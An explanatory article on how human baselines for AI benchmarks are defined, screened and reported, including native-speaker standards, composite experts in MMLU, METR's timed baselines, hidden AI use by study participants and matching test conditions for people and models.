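| Tier | Speakers | Grammatical errors | Fillers | Answers that stay on topic | Answers that end up summarizing the main point |
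|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 4 | 0.18% | 4% | 100% | 54% |
| 2 | 3 | 0.33% | 4% | 79% | 37% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.27% | 6% | 79% | 28% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.41% | 2% | 75% | 10% |

The tiers did not differ significantly in grammatical errors, fillers, range of vocabulary or use of rare words. With two to four speakers in each tier, only a very large difference would have been significant, so grammar may still matter. Brooks and Call found clearer differences in what speakers did with the language. The best ones stated a clear thesis, answered the actual question and connected it to new ideas. One, asked about military technology, went on to discuss policies for veterans who survive with lifelong injuries.

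These skills involve argument as much as language, and many people lack them even in their native language. Brooks and Call still want to keep level 5. They point out that some speakers do reach it, and that the FBI requires it of anyone who tests other people's speaking.

### Whether native performance is the right goal

James Lantolf and William Frawley in 1985, and Lyle Bachman and Sandra Savignon in 1986, were among the early critics of the American oral proficiency tests and the native-speaker standard behind them. Cook later objected to treating native speakers as the only legitimate point of reference for learners. Barbara Seidlhofer, who studies English as an international language, noted in 2005 that the vast majority of conversations in English involve no native speakers. Many learners also have other goals. For a pilot or an engineer, being clear to other learners may matter more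 than knowing the idioms of one country.

Alan Davies, a British specialist in language testing, defended the ideal in *Does Language Testing Need the Native Speaker?* (2011). He distinguishes the individual's grammar, the community's grammar and the grammar that belongs to the human capacity for language, and argues that the community's is the one that matters in teaching and testing. That grammar is an idealization, represented by the standard language, and the native speaker stands in for it. Schools teach the standard language to native-speaking children as well as to foreigners, so both have the same goal, and a second-language speaker may come to control the language as well as a native speaker does.

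This is a good defense of having an ideal, but it gives up much of the original assumption. If the native speaker stands for the standard language, the ideal has become a performance standard, and it no longer matters whether real native speakers perform alike or at the top. Testers could then describe the standard language directly. They would still have to decide whose standard to use, since educated speakers in London, Lagos and Chicago follow slightly different ones.

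### Levels that describe what people can do

The Council of Europe's Common European Framework of Reference for Languages (CEFR), published in 2001, defines six levels of proficiency, from A1 to C2, through "can do" statements about observable performance. A person at C2, the highest level, can convey finer shades of meaning precisely and can backtrack around a difficulty so smoothly that the listener hardly notices. The Council states that C2 is meant to capture the precision and ease typical of highly successful learners, and that it does not imply native-speaker or near-native competence.

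The change makes a score easier to use. European universities commonly require B2 for admission. Deygers summarizes this level as understanding the main ideas of complex texts, producing clear and detailed ones and sustaining an argument. An admissions officer can compare this list with the demands of a degree course, which would be much harder with a score of "sixty percent of the way to a native speaker". The framework still mentions native speakers, but as people with whom someone at B2 can interact fluently rather than as the top of the scale.

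"Can do" statements still need evidence that they measure what their authors intended. Hulstijn objects that the six levels lack empirical support, according to an abstract on *Jan H. Hulstijn*, John Benjamins' list of his work. He has also argued that the higher levels mix language ability with intellectual ability, because people with little education can't reach them. Some native speakers would then fall below C2 for reasons that have little to do with their command of the language.

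US agencies have been moving in the same direction. A working group of government employees drafted new level descriptions between 2014 and 2021. The Interagency Language Roundtable leaves each agency to decide whether to adopt them, and the State Department did so in 2022. Sawyer, writing as head of the department's language testing unit, says in *Language Testing Reforms* that the new descriptions no longer mention the native speaker because definitions of the term vary and native speakers' proficiency ranges across the levels. The ideal native speaker had in effect defined level 5. The department merged that level with 4 and 4+, partly because testers found the three hard to tell apart and partly because none of its jobs requires more than a 4.

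### The composite expert

AI researchers have their own versions of the ideal native speaker. A well-known one comes from MMLU, a benchmark of 15,908 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that unspecialized workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, answered 34.5 percent of questions correctly, where guessing would give 25 percent. It puts "expert-level accuracy" at about 89.8 percent.

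The second figure is an estimate. For subjects based on real exams, Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of a test taker at the 95th percentile, which is around 87 percent for the US medical licensing exams. Where they lacked such data, they made what they call an educated guess. They then combined these figures into the 89.8 percent estimate, which is not the score of anyone who took the whole benchmark.

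The resulting expert is a composite of top scorers in medicine, law, physics, history and dozens of other subjects. If results in different exams were unrelated, one person in 20 would reach the 95th percentile in a given exam, one in 400 would reach it in two exams, and one in 3.2 million would reach it in five. Good students tend to do well in several subjects, so the true shares are higher, but it is hard to imagine anyone reaching the 95th percentile in all 57.

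A real expert would probably score much lower. Suppose a doctor answers 90 percent correctly in ten subjects close to medicine and does no better than the online workers in the other 47. Counting each subject equally, her average is

(10 × 90 + 47 × 34.5) / 57 = 44.2

That is almost identical to the 43.9 percent that GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, scored in the original paper. If she had a good general education and averaged 60 percent in the other subjects, she would score about 65 percent, roughly 25 points below "expert level".

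"Expert" also means different things in different subjects. MMLU covers both high school and professional subjects, and its high school psychology questions resemble those in Advanced Placement (AP) exams, which American high school students take for college credit. A test taker at the 95th percentile of such an exam is a very good high school student. In professional medicine, someone at that percentile is a very good candidate for a medical license, who may have less experience than most practicing doctors.

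The composite is still useful for some purposes. For example, a company that wants one system to answer questions from every department might reasonably compare it with the best specialist in each. But a model that scores 90 percent has matched an imaginary team of specialists, each answering only the questions in their own field. In 2020, GPT-3 scored higher than the online workers, the only people Hendrycks and colleagues report having tested, but far lower than the composite, so whether it was above or below "human level" depended on which of the two figures a reader chose.

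### College seniors and "PhD-level" systems

Other benchmarks have tested real people but used a label that overstates their expertise. MMMU, which combines text and images, reports accuracy of 76.2 to 88.6 percent for "human experts". According to *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), these experts were 90 college seniors, three in each of 30 subjects, who could consult textbooks. They are a sensible group to test on college-level questions, but most readers would take "human expert" to mean someone further along in their career.

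The label has since carried over to *MMMU-Pro* (2024), a harder successor to the original test that includes questions that appear only as images. Its developers considered new human tests too slow and expensive, so they estimated expert performance from the old answers, with an upper figure of 85.4 percent. They justified this partly by saying that the content and difficulty of the questions had not changed. They also argued that human experts "inherently excel" at combining what they see with what they read, so they would do about as well with images alone. That may well be true, but it is an assumption about experts that a test could have checked.

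"PhD-level" is even less precise. A doctorate shows that someone completed original research in one narrow field. It does not correspond to any particular score on a set of questions, and a person with a doctorate in chemistry may know little more biology than other science graduates. Describing a system that answers hard questions in physics, chemistry and biology as "PhD-level" therefore compares it with another composite. Even within one field, the phrase covers everyone from a new PhD graduate to a professor with forty years of experience.

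*SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting the results of scientific experiments, has a more informative human baseline. Its developers recruited a separate group of specialists and published their qualifications: 74.4 percent had doctorates, 17.9 percent master's degrees and 7.7 percent bachelor's degrees. They matched each person's expertise to the subfield of the questions, so that a low score would reflect the difficulty of the task rather than, say, a chemist's ignorance of biology. Each specialist answered the questions twice, the second time with the same background information the AI systems received. About a quarter of the group had no doctorate, so "PhD-level" would be a slightly inaccurate label even for this baseline.

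### The well-educated adult

Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, is also the lead author of *A Definition of AGI*, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard for "cognitive versatility and proficiency" to avoid a composite expert. The paper explicitly rules out a "superhuman aggregate" of everything that well-educated people know between them. It divides cognition into ten abilities, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a widely used model of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10 percent of an "AGI score". In 2025, GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories.

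These percentages come from points that assessors award when a system meets thresholds set out in the paper, and they are not shares of any measured human performance. A system gets credit for everyday common sense if it scores above 85 percent on one existing AI benchmark and above 80 percent on another. For science, a top mark of 5 on the AP exams in two subjects is enough for full credit. According to the paper, a 5 often corresponds to about the 80th percentile of test takers or better.

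For general knowledge, a system needs only two of three sciences, two of five social sciences and two of four branches of history, but a person who followed the AP route would still need top marks in six subjects. They would also have to do well in mathematics up to calculus, visual reasoning, memory, musical rhythm and several kinds of speed test. If 80 percent of adults could earn full marks on each of the ten abilities, and the abilities were unrelated, only about 11 percent would earn full marks on all ten. The abilities are related, so the share would be higher, but it could still be well below 80 percent.

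The paper acknowledges some of this in its discussion of limitations. A score of 100 percent represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything tested, "rather than well-educated in the sense of having a college degree". The government scale's definition of "well-educated" didn't necessarily require a degree either. Both use an ordinary phrase for someone considerably more accomplished than most people it normally describes.

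Critics disagree about how serious this is. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, rates the definition highly because it specifies its reference class precisely and draws on population norms. That rating is fair for the underlying tests of human ability, which psychologists have refined for about a century, but less convincing for the "well-educated adult". The definition is precise about tasks and thresholds, but it doesn't describe these adults precisely enough for a researcher to recruit a sample of them.

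*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects the goal of matching an educated adult. It argues that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so this goal would define general intelligence inconsistently and too narrowly. It proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks instead. The argument resembles Cook's objection to the native speaker, because in both cases the ideal may be a poor goal even for someone who could reach it. It has less force against claims about human-level AI, which require some comparison with people.

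### Declaring an ideal as a standard

Examiners often use imaginary people, such as the NextGen bar exam's candidate who only just deserves a license. The description is useful even if nobody finds a real person who fits it. Bar examiners present it as a standard and don't report the imaginary candidate's score as if someone had taken the exam. AI evaluators can legitimately use an idealised person too, provided they declare it as a standard and keep it separate from measurements of real people.

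*Knowing When Not to Answer* is a good example of how to report an assumed human baseline. The benchmark tests whether AI systems decline to answer when the evidence is missing. Its figure for a strong human expert combines MMMU results with assumed accuracies of 90 percent on questions about documents and 98.5 percent on questions with no answer. The paper states that this figure is "not an empirically measured value" because no one tested people on the benchmark. It also recalculates the figure using low and high assumptions about experts' accuracy in science and technology (72.9 and 84.8 percent), so readers can see how much the result depends on those assumptions.

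Hendrycks and colleagues also described their 89.8 percent figure for MMLU as an estimate and acknowledged the guesswork. The number becomes misleading when someone copies it into a chart under the label "human expert", next to scores that AI systems actually achieved. The label "Estimated 95th percentile of exam takers, subject by subject" is longer, but it would stop readers from assuming that a group of experts had taken the test.

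## Recruiting and screening the people who take the test

Researchers who measure a human baseline rarely keep everyone they recruit. They turn some people away before the test and discard other people's results afterwards. Some of these exclusions make the baseline more accurate, but others leave it representing a more able group than the reference population.

### Eligibility, effort and performance

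An eligibility screen checks whether someone belongs to the reference population. If that population is licensed lawyers, for example, researchers can look up each applicant in the state's register. An effort screen checks whether participants tried and followed the rules, usually by looking for blank answers, random clicking or the use of forbidden tools. A performance screen removes people because they scored badly.

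Researchers can justify eligibility and effort screens before they see any answers. Eligibility screens follow from the definition of the population, and effort screens are justified because a baseline should show what people can do when they try. A performance screen, by contrast, removes low scorers who belong to the population, so the baseline describes only its more successful members. Martínez dropped low scorers when he compared GPT-4 with people who had passed the bar exam, but he gave the smaller group its own name and reported results for the wider groups alongside it.

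A screen meant to remove careless participants can easily remove less able ones too. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, gave 250 online workers a survey with a multiple-choice question that checked whether they had understood a paragraph. About 9 percent of those who showed no sign of using AI got it wrong. Some were probably careless, but others may have been weak readers. On a benchmark that involves reading, excluding all of them would raise the human baseline.

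### How a performance screen inflates the baseline

Suppose people average 60 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10 and a reliability of 0.6. Researchers keep only the top half. In a bell curve, the top half averages 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, so the baseline becomes

60 + 0.8 × 10 = 68

Part of this 8-point gain is luck. Some people reached the top half because they guessed well or happened to get questions they knew, and they can't expect the same luck next time. With a reliability of 0.6, only 60 percent of the group's advantage carries over to a parallel test, which has different questions of the same kind and difficulty:

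60 + 0.6 × 8 = 64.8

The original baseline is therefore 8 points too high for the whole population and about 3 points too high for the people the researchers kept. A model that gets 66 scores above both groups' expected averages on a fresh test, but it would appear below the human baseline on a chart.

Researchers can remove the effect of luck by screening people on one set of items and measuring them on another. The resulting score, 64.8, is a fair estimate for the top half but not for the whole group, so researchers should also report how many people they excluded and why.

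### METR's timed baselines

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the length, in human working time, of tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing. Any error in the human times therefore carries over to the model's result.

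For the longer tasks, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They had about five years of experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. On these tasks, 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. On a set of tasks that take seconds, METR's own employees succeeded in 236 of 249 attempts. That rate is high partly because the researchers had dropped any short task that more than one person failed.

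For most tasks, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times and leaves out the failures. (The geometric mean of n times is the nth root of their product, which gives less weight to very slow attempts than an ordinary average does.) This is a performance screen applied to attempts instead of people. Suppose three people finish a task in 1, 2 and 4 hours, while two others give up after 4 and 8 hours. The successful times give

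(1 × 2 × 4)^(1/3) = 2 hours

The two who gave up would have needed more than 4 and 8 hours, so the figure for all five people is at least

(1 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 8)^(1/5) ≈ 3 hours

Leaving out failed attempts makes tasks look shorter and the models that complete them look less capable. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this bias and expect it to be greatest on long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded. They left out failures partly because many seemed to have causes that don't apply to AI, such as boredom or an interruption. One of the paper's main authors confirms in a January note for METR (2026) that treating a failed attempt of X hours as evidence that the task takes longer than X hours would increase the measured lengths. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* adds that different engineers succeeded at different tasks, so the times describe the top performers on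 each task, not METR's average engineer.

Some tasks have no usable human times. In the original study, researchers estimated the lengths of 21 of the 169 tasks themselves, and according to the January note, most of the longer tasks lack baselines. These missing baselines matter more as models improve. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* still uses the geometric mean of successful times, and since May 2026 it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

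### TasteVal's expert baseline

Keeping only the best attempt is a more extreme way of selecting on scores. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) did this when comparing AI models with 24 human experts on eight machine learning research problems. The person or model being tested chooses the experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent writes and runs the code.

The researchers recruited people with research experience directly related to the problem, who had recently worked at organizations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They paid each expert to spend 4 to 16 hours studying the relevant field and writing a short literature review, and few human baselines involve this much preparation. While preparing, the experts saw only a general summary of the problem. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The median expert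 worked for 67 hours, and an attempt cost $9,123 on average, including wages of $119 an hour.

The experts still had trouble with the test's format after the preparation. An automated monitor rejected 5.6 of their proposals per attempt, compared with 0.5 for Claude Opus 5.5, the best model. Most of the experts' rejected proposals left out necessary details. Their rejection rate fell with practice and was 69 percent lower in the last ten hours of computing time than in the first ten. Rejected proposals used no computing time, so they may not have affected the results much.

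At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt became the baseline. There were 24 attempts at eight problems, an average of three per problem. The expected best score rises with the number of people, so problems with more attempts tend to have a tougher baseline. If scores are normally distributed, the expected best of three is about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. Jaffe and Sherburn found large differences between the experts, so a typical expert probably did much worse than the baseline.

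Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this baseline, so it needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. That is more impressive than beating the average expert. The 95 percent interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, but the calculation treats the human results as fixed, so it leaves out the uncertainty from having recruited these 24 experts and not 24 others.

### Credentials, skill and specialty

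Degrees, licenses and job titles are convenient eligibility criteria because researchers can check them in advance, but they are a weaker guide to how well someone will do a particular task. Kwa and colleagues gave five real problems from one of METR's software projects to METR's contractors and to the code's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. One problem took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81 minutes, although both solutions earned full marks.

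The maintainers already knew the code, though they were not necessarily better programmers. The AI models' results fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR therefore describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, and says its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need. Overestimating the times makes models look more capable and leaving out failed attempts makes them look less capable, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

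A short qualifying test can provide more direct evidence of skill. For a baseline of Python programmers, researchers might ask applicants to write a simple working program. Selecting people by performance in this way is legitimate if the test uses different items from the benchmark and the researchers describe the population as "people who can write a simple program in Python". But if the qualifying test is nearly as hard as the benchmark, the baseline will represent only people who were likely to do well.

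Researchers can also test groups with different credentials and report their results separately. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a benchmark of cognitive abilities, includes results from 12 high school students, 12 PhD students and 12 IT engineers with at least a bachelor's degree. Each participant received $70 if their submission passed "quality screens". Interpreting the groups' averages requires knowing whether such screens check for effort or correct answers.

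As with MMLU's composite expert, the baseline also depends on whether specialists answer questions outside their own field. GPQA's non-experts were specialists from other fields. Suppose half of a benchmark's questions are about virology and half about chemistry, and specialists average 70 percent in their own field and 40 percent in the other. The baseline is 55 percent if everyone answers every question, and 70 percent if each person answers only questions in their own field. A model that scores 60 percent would be above the specialists in the first case and below them in the second.

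### Pay, motivation and dropout

Badly designed pay can lower human scores. METR paid its contractors bonuses for completing tasks and for being faster than others, so someone stuck on a hard task could expect to earn more by making a quick guess or giving up and starting another. Kwa and colleagues calculated that the contractors' own time horizon was only about 90 minutes, even though METR paid them for up to eight hours per task. The researchers consider this figure artificially low. A direct comparison would have put OpenAI's o3, the best model in the study, ahead of experienced professionals, with a horizon of 110 minutes.

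*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how sensitive such comparisons can be to the human baseline. The post uses a different kind of horizon, the task length at which the model's success rate equals that of METR's contractors. In a comment, its author calculates that if well-motivated people did about twice as well as the contractors on the longest tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would be only 35.9 minutes. The author's estimate of when AI reaches human level moves only from early to late 2026, but the horizon itself is nearly meaningless without better human data.

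Performance bonuses can also encourage cheating. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which measures how much AI helps beginners with biology, most participants in the written tasks worked on site for an hourly wage with no performance bonus. The researchers couldn't rule out secret AI use, but they argue that this arrangement left little or no incentive for it. It also left less financial incentive to do well. For tests on which effort improves scores, a reasonable compromise is to pay bonuses but supervise people closely.

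Dropout can have the same effect as a performance screen, because people who are struggling are often more likely to leave. Suppose 100 people start a test and the 60 who finish average 70 points. If the other 40 would have averaged 45, the average for all 100 is

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 45 = 60

Researchers can calculate a plausible range for what the average score would have been if everyone had finished the test. It would be 70 if the people who left were as able as those who stayed, but could be as low as 52 if they would have scored only the 25 points that guessing earns. Readers can calculate this range themselves if a report states how many people started and how many finished.

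### Participants who secretly use AI

If participants secretly get answers from a chatbot, a human baseline partly measures AI. The most direct evidence on how often this happens comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). The study covered 408 workers on Prolific, an online platform for recruiting research participants, who used ChatGPT at least weekly and agreed to share their chat histories. The researchers matched the histories with records of 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026 and found that ChatGPT had helped with only 1 percent. About 68 percent of the workers had used it for at least one submission, but 5 percent accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions.

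This is good news for online research, but the rate could be higher for human baselines. Workers were more likely to use ChatGPT in longer and better-paid studies, as human baseline studies often are. About half of the assisted submissions involved knowledge or reasoning, which many benchmarks test. The study also missed other AI services, which about three-quarters of the workers used more than once a month, and excluded submissions that took over two hours. On the other hand, weekly ChatGPT users probably rely on AI more than the average Prolific worker.

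Other estimates are much higher. Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and on Amazon Mechanical Turk. They suspected 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk of using AI, mainly because of how those participants copied and pasted text. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (2026) cites an estimate of about 30 percent for a text-summarizing task on Prolific.

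The table shows how these rates would change a baseline if people average 60 points unaided and AI scores 90. The last column assumes 20 participants, each equally likely to cheat.

| Setting of the estimate | Rate of AI use | Average score | Chance that at least one of 20 people used AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific, many kinds of study | 1% | 60.3 | 18% |
| Prolific, drone survey | 8% | 62.4 | 81% |
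| Prolific, summarizing text | 30% | 69.0 | 99.9% |
| Mechanical Turk, drone survey | 84% | 85.2 | Almost 100% |

An average can survive a little cheating, but a "best human" baseline can't, since a single person using AI could set it.

Simple precautions against AI use have mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 people on Prolific not to use AI, they suspected none of them of using it, compared with 4 of the 50 who weren't asked, a difference too small to show that the request worked. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk seemed to reduce AI use to somewhere above 27 percent, but 29 percent of the responses were now useless, such as "yes" to an open question. Asking people afterwards whether they had used AI didn't help on Prolific, where everyone denied it.

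Participants who cheat are also usually still paid. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved payment for 99.6 percent of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 for which the instructions clearly prohibited AI. In a survey for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), 44 of 100 researchers who had collected written answers online said they had noticed AI-generated ones. About one in seven of those 44 had kept such answers in their data without treating them differently.

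Traditional attention checks do little to stop a capable AI agent. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an agent that passed 99.8 percent of quality checks over 6,000 trials. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that he overstates the threat, though one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Westwood's result shows that a determined cheat could get past these checks, but the chat histories suggest that few people on Prolific currently cheat often.

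Removing answers because they look too good could exclude the most able people and make a benchmark's human baseline too low. In Xu and Malkin's study, two human raters relying on this kind of judgment missed 11 participants whom copy-and-paste records or their own admissions had identified, and suspected 6 others without such evidence. Screen recordings are better evidence because they show what people did, regardless of how well they scored. METR used them to discard attempts that involved forbidden AI tools.

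### What developers report

*STREAM*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, has three criteria for human baselines. Each has a minimum requirement and further details that earn full credit.

| Criterion | Minimum | Full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Number and qualifications, including experts' fields and their education or experience | How developers recruited them, and any likely sampling bias, such as taking all experts from one research group |
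| Results | Summary statistics, such as the mean | Uncertainty, and any differences between the human and AI versions of the test |
| Conditions | Time allowed and resources available | Incentives, time actually spent, and problems such as poor motivation or broken rules |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* applies these criteria even if another organization tested the people. Developers without a human baseline have to explain why and offer another way to interpret the score. The criteria don't explicitly cover how many people dropped out or how many the researchers excluded, and adding both numbers would be useful.

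In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write the standard, used it to assess reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They chose these reports, all of which predate the standard, because they were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria, not all of which concern human baselines, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were only partly met, and 7 were met by none. The counts were lower for individual tests. Google DeepMind's report at least partly met no more than 5 of the 19 applicable criteria for any test, and Anthropic's no more than 11 of 23. OpenAI's at least partly met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

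All three developers used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about solving problems in laboratory procedures. OpenAI and Anthropic gave human experts' scores but no confidence intervals for their models. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added published human scores for all six of Google DeepMind's chemical and biological tests. Gemini scored higher than the experts on three and may have matched them on the other three. Readers could not have learned this from the original chart.

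Even this comparison is flawed, as Reed and colleagues point out, because the virologists had to identify every correct option in each question, whereas Gemini had to choose only one. The model o3 scored 59 percent when it had to choose one option and 44 percent when it had to identify all the correct ones, although the two sets of questions also differed slightly.

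## Test conditions and scoring rules for people and models

Even with the same people and questions, a change in test conditions can move human scores as far as the change of answer format moved o3's score on the virology test. A human baseline therefore depends on who took part, how long they had, what resources they could use, and how the researchers combined several people's answers into one score.

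### Four ways of looking at the same pictures

Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanVQA*, measured this effect for visual question answering, in which a person or an AI system answers questions about images. They first checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks for this task. Fifty-two had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one stated a time limit for the people tested, and only one gave the screen resolution. The original studies may have been careful, as Kang and colleagues point out, but the reports don't give enough detail to tell.

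For their own experiment, the researchers took 96 items from each of ten sets of benchmark questions, 960 in all. They reduced each item to the correct answer and one wrong option, so the chance score is 50 percent. The main results come from 100 people recruited online through Prolific. Another 20 took the same test in person, and 33 took a version with the original answer options. The 153 participants completed 35,136 trials in total.

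Each of the 100 online participants answered 240 items, 60 in each of four viewing conditions. Nobody saw an item twice, but the researchers rotated the items across participants so that each one appeared in every condition.

| Condition | Time with the image | When people first saw the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glimpse | 80 milliseconds | After the image | 66.9% |
| Cued glimpse | 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 68.7% |
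| Free viewing | As long as they liked | After the image | 75.8% |
| Guided search | As long as they liked | Before the image | 81.0% |

People can get the gist of a scene in 80 milliseconds but usually can't move their eyes in that time. Seeing the question first added 5 points when people had unlimited time but less than 2 when they had only a glimpse, presumably because a glimpse left too little time to search for what the question asked about. The gap between the hardest and easiest conditions was 14 points overall and reached 24 on the RealWorldQA benchmark.

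Kang and colleagues also tested 20 AI models on the same items. Thirteen outscored people in the glimpse condition, but only six outscored people in guided search. Whether the other seven were above human level therefore depended on how people had viewed the images. The researchers recommend guided search as the standard because it is closest to how models take these tests, but they don't consider it the limit of what people can do.

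The answer format mattered too. On 192 of the items, accuracy in guided search was 73.6 percent with two options and 57.8 percent with the original options, of which there were four on average. Most of this drop probably comes from fewer lucky guesses. If someone knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest among m options, their expected score is

k + (1 − k)/m

A score of 73.6 percent with two options implies that k, the share of questions answered from knowledge rather than by guessing, is about 47 percent. With four options, the same k would give a score of about 60 percent, close to the actual result.

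### Published scores that are hard to reproduce

Three of the benchmarks already had a published human score, which Kang and colleagues compared with their own results.

| Benchmark | Published score | Glimpse | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground | 89.5% | 66.5% | 87.5% |
| MMVP | 95.7% | 65.1% | 82.5% |
| V-Star | 98.95% | 48.0% | 60.6% |

The comparison is approximate because the published scores cover each whole benchmark in its original format, whereas Kang and colleagues used a sample of 96 two-option items. The change of format is unlikely to explain the gaps for MMVP and V-Star, because it should have made the test easier. V-Star normally offers more than two options, and MMVP's published score counts a pair of questions only if both answers are right. A random sample of 96 items is also very unlikely to be so much harder than the rest of V-Star.

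The viewing conditions are a more plausible explanation. V-Star's questions concern small details in large images, but participants saw each image at a fixed size, at most 6.7 inches wide, and could not zoom in. On one V-Star item, at most two in five people found the answer in any condition, while most of the models got it right. A model that scores 70 percent on these items has outscored people who may not have been able to see the answer. Kang and colleagues advise researchers to let people zoom in or to label the human score as limited by the display.

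### What "the same conditions" should mean

Identical test conditions can handicap either people or models. For example, a rigid answer format can cause a model to fail a question it could otherwise answer. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) cites Firestone's distinction between performance (what someone does on a particular test) and competence (what they are capable of). A fair comparison should give both sides a reasonable chance to show their competence.

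Time is the hardest condition to match, because a minute means something different for a person and a computer. Some researchers count another resource instead, such as the actions taken in ARC Prize's puzzle games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a rule that stops a model once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. The rule has little effect on a model's score, because the score for a level is the square of the ratio of the human baseline's actions to the model's, and a model that took five times as many actions would earn only 4 percent.

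Access to tools is easier to match between people and models than some other test conditions. *LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI models with five undergraduates and five PhD participants on 100 questions about laboratory work in organic synthesis. The people and models received the same text and images, and none could use outside resources. By contrast, METR let people use AI tools on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended tasks in machine learning research, and Kwa and colleagues warn that this may have raised the human scores. People with AI tools are a sensible baseline for deciding whether a system can work without a human partner, but not for comparing it with unaided people.

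Practice is harder to control for models than for people. The players in ARC Prize's study had never seen the games, whereas a developer may have trained a model on thousands of similar ones. Developers can also build a harness, which is software that manages a model's inputs, memory and tools. One harness, built by researchers who had studied three of the public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game, but the model's score stayed at 0 on a different game. ARC Prize therefore excludes specially prepared systems from its official ranking.

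Small differences in instructions can also matter. Li and colleagues told the models to give one main cause and one best solution for each part of a question, and not to list alternatives, but told people to be direct and concise. The marking rules gave credit only for the first substantive claim, so a person who mentioned a minor cause before the main one could lose marks. The models' instructions helped them avoid this mistake. The goal people are given also affects the result, because people who stop at a threshold score don't show how much better they could have done. METR told people to reach a threshold on most of its longer tasks, but on RE-Bench it told them to score as high as they could in eight hours.

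It is fair to let a model try again if it returned no answer, and Li and colleagues allowed up to ten attempts in that case. Keeping the best of ten answers would be unfair, because the model would be taking a different test from the one people took.

### Matched conditions or each side at its best

The main argument for matching conditions is that it makes score differences easier to interpret. If a model has a calculator and a person doesn't, the model's lead may come from the calculator. *ARC-AGI-3* similarly argues that a score achieved with a harness partly measures the intelligence of the people who designed the harness.

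Few people work without search engines, notes or colleagues, and companies often give their models tools. A test that denies these aids to both people and models is fair but may predict little about real work. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that people without enough time, resources or motivation produce an artificially low baseline, which can make a model seem more dangerous than it is. It suggests that test designers often imitate the conditions a likely attacker would face.

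The choice of test conditions should therefore depend on the claim. Matched conditions suit a claim about ability, such as "the model reasons better than chemists do". Testing people and models each under their own best conditions suits a claim about results, such as "a laboratory would make fewer mistakes with the model". In both cases, the items, answer options and scoring should be the same for people and models. If a developer spends weeks refining a model's prompts but gives people five minutes of instructions, the test doesn't measure people at their best.

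### Mean, median, best and majority

Researchers also have to choose how to combine several people's scores into one baseline. The LabOPBench results show how much this choice can matter, even in a small and fairly uniform group.

| Baseline | Five undergraduates | Five PhD participants |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 31.0% | 45.9% |
| Median | 30.3% | 46.6% |
| Best person | 34.4% | 48.4% |

The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 43.7 percent, which is below all three PhD baselines but above one of the five PhD participants, who scored 40.8 percent. That participant's score pulled the PhD mean below the median, which is less sensitive to a single unusual result. The PhD scores had a standard deviation of 3.0 points, so the standard error of their mean is 3.0/√5, or about 1.3 points. The model's shortfall of 2.2 points could easily be due to which five people took part.

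A median baseline can describe someone better than the typical person if it leaves out people who failed. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a harness for interactive games, uses two human baselines. On one set of games, a score of 100 is the median player's performance. On ARC-AGI-3, the baseline for each level is the median among first-time players who completed it. If five of ten people complete a level, the median player among those five is the third-best of the ten.

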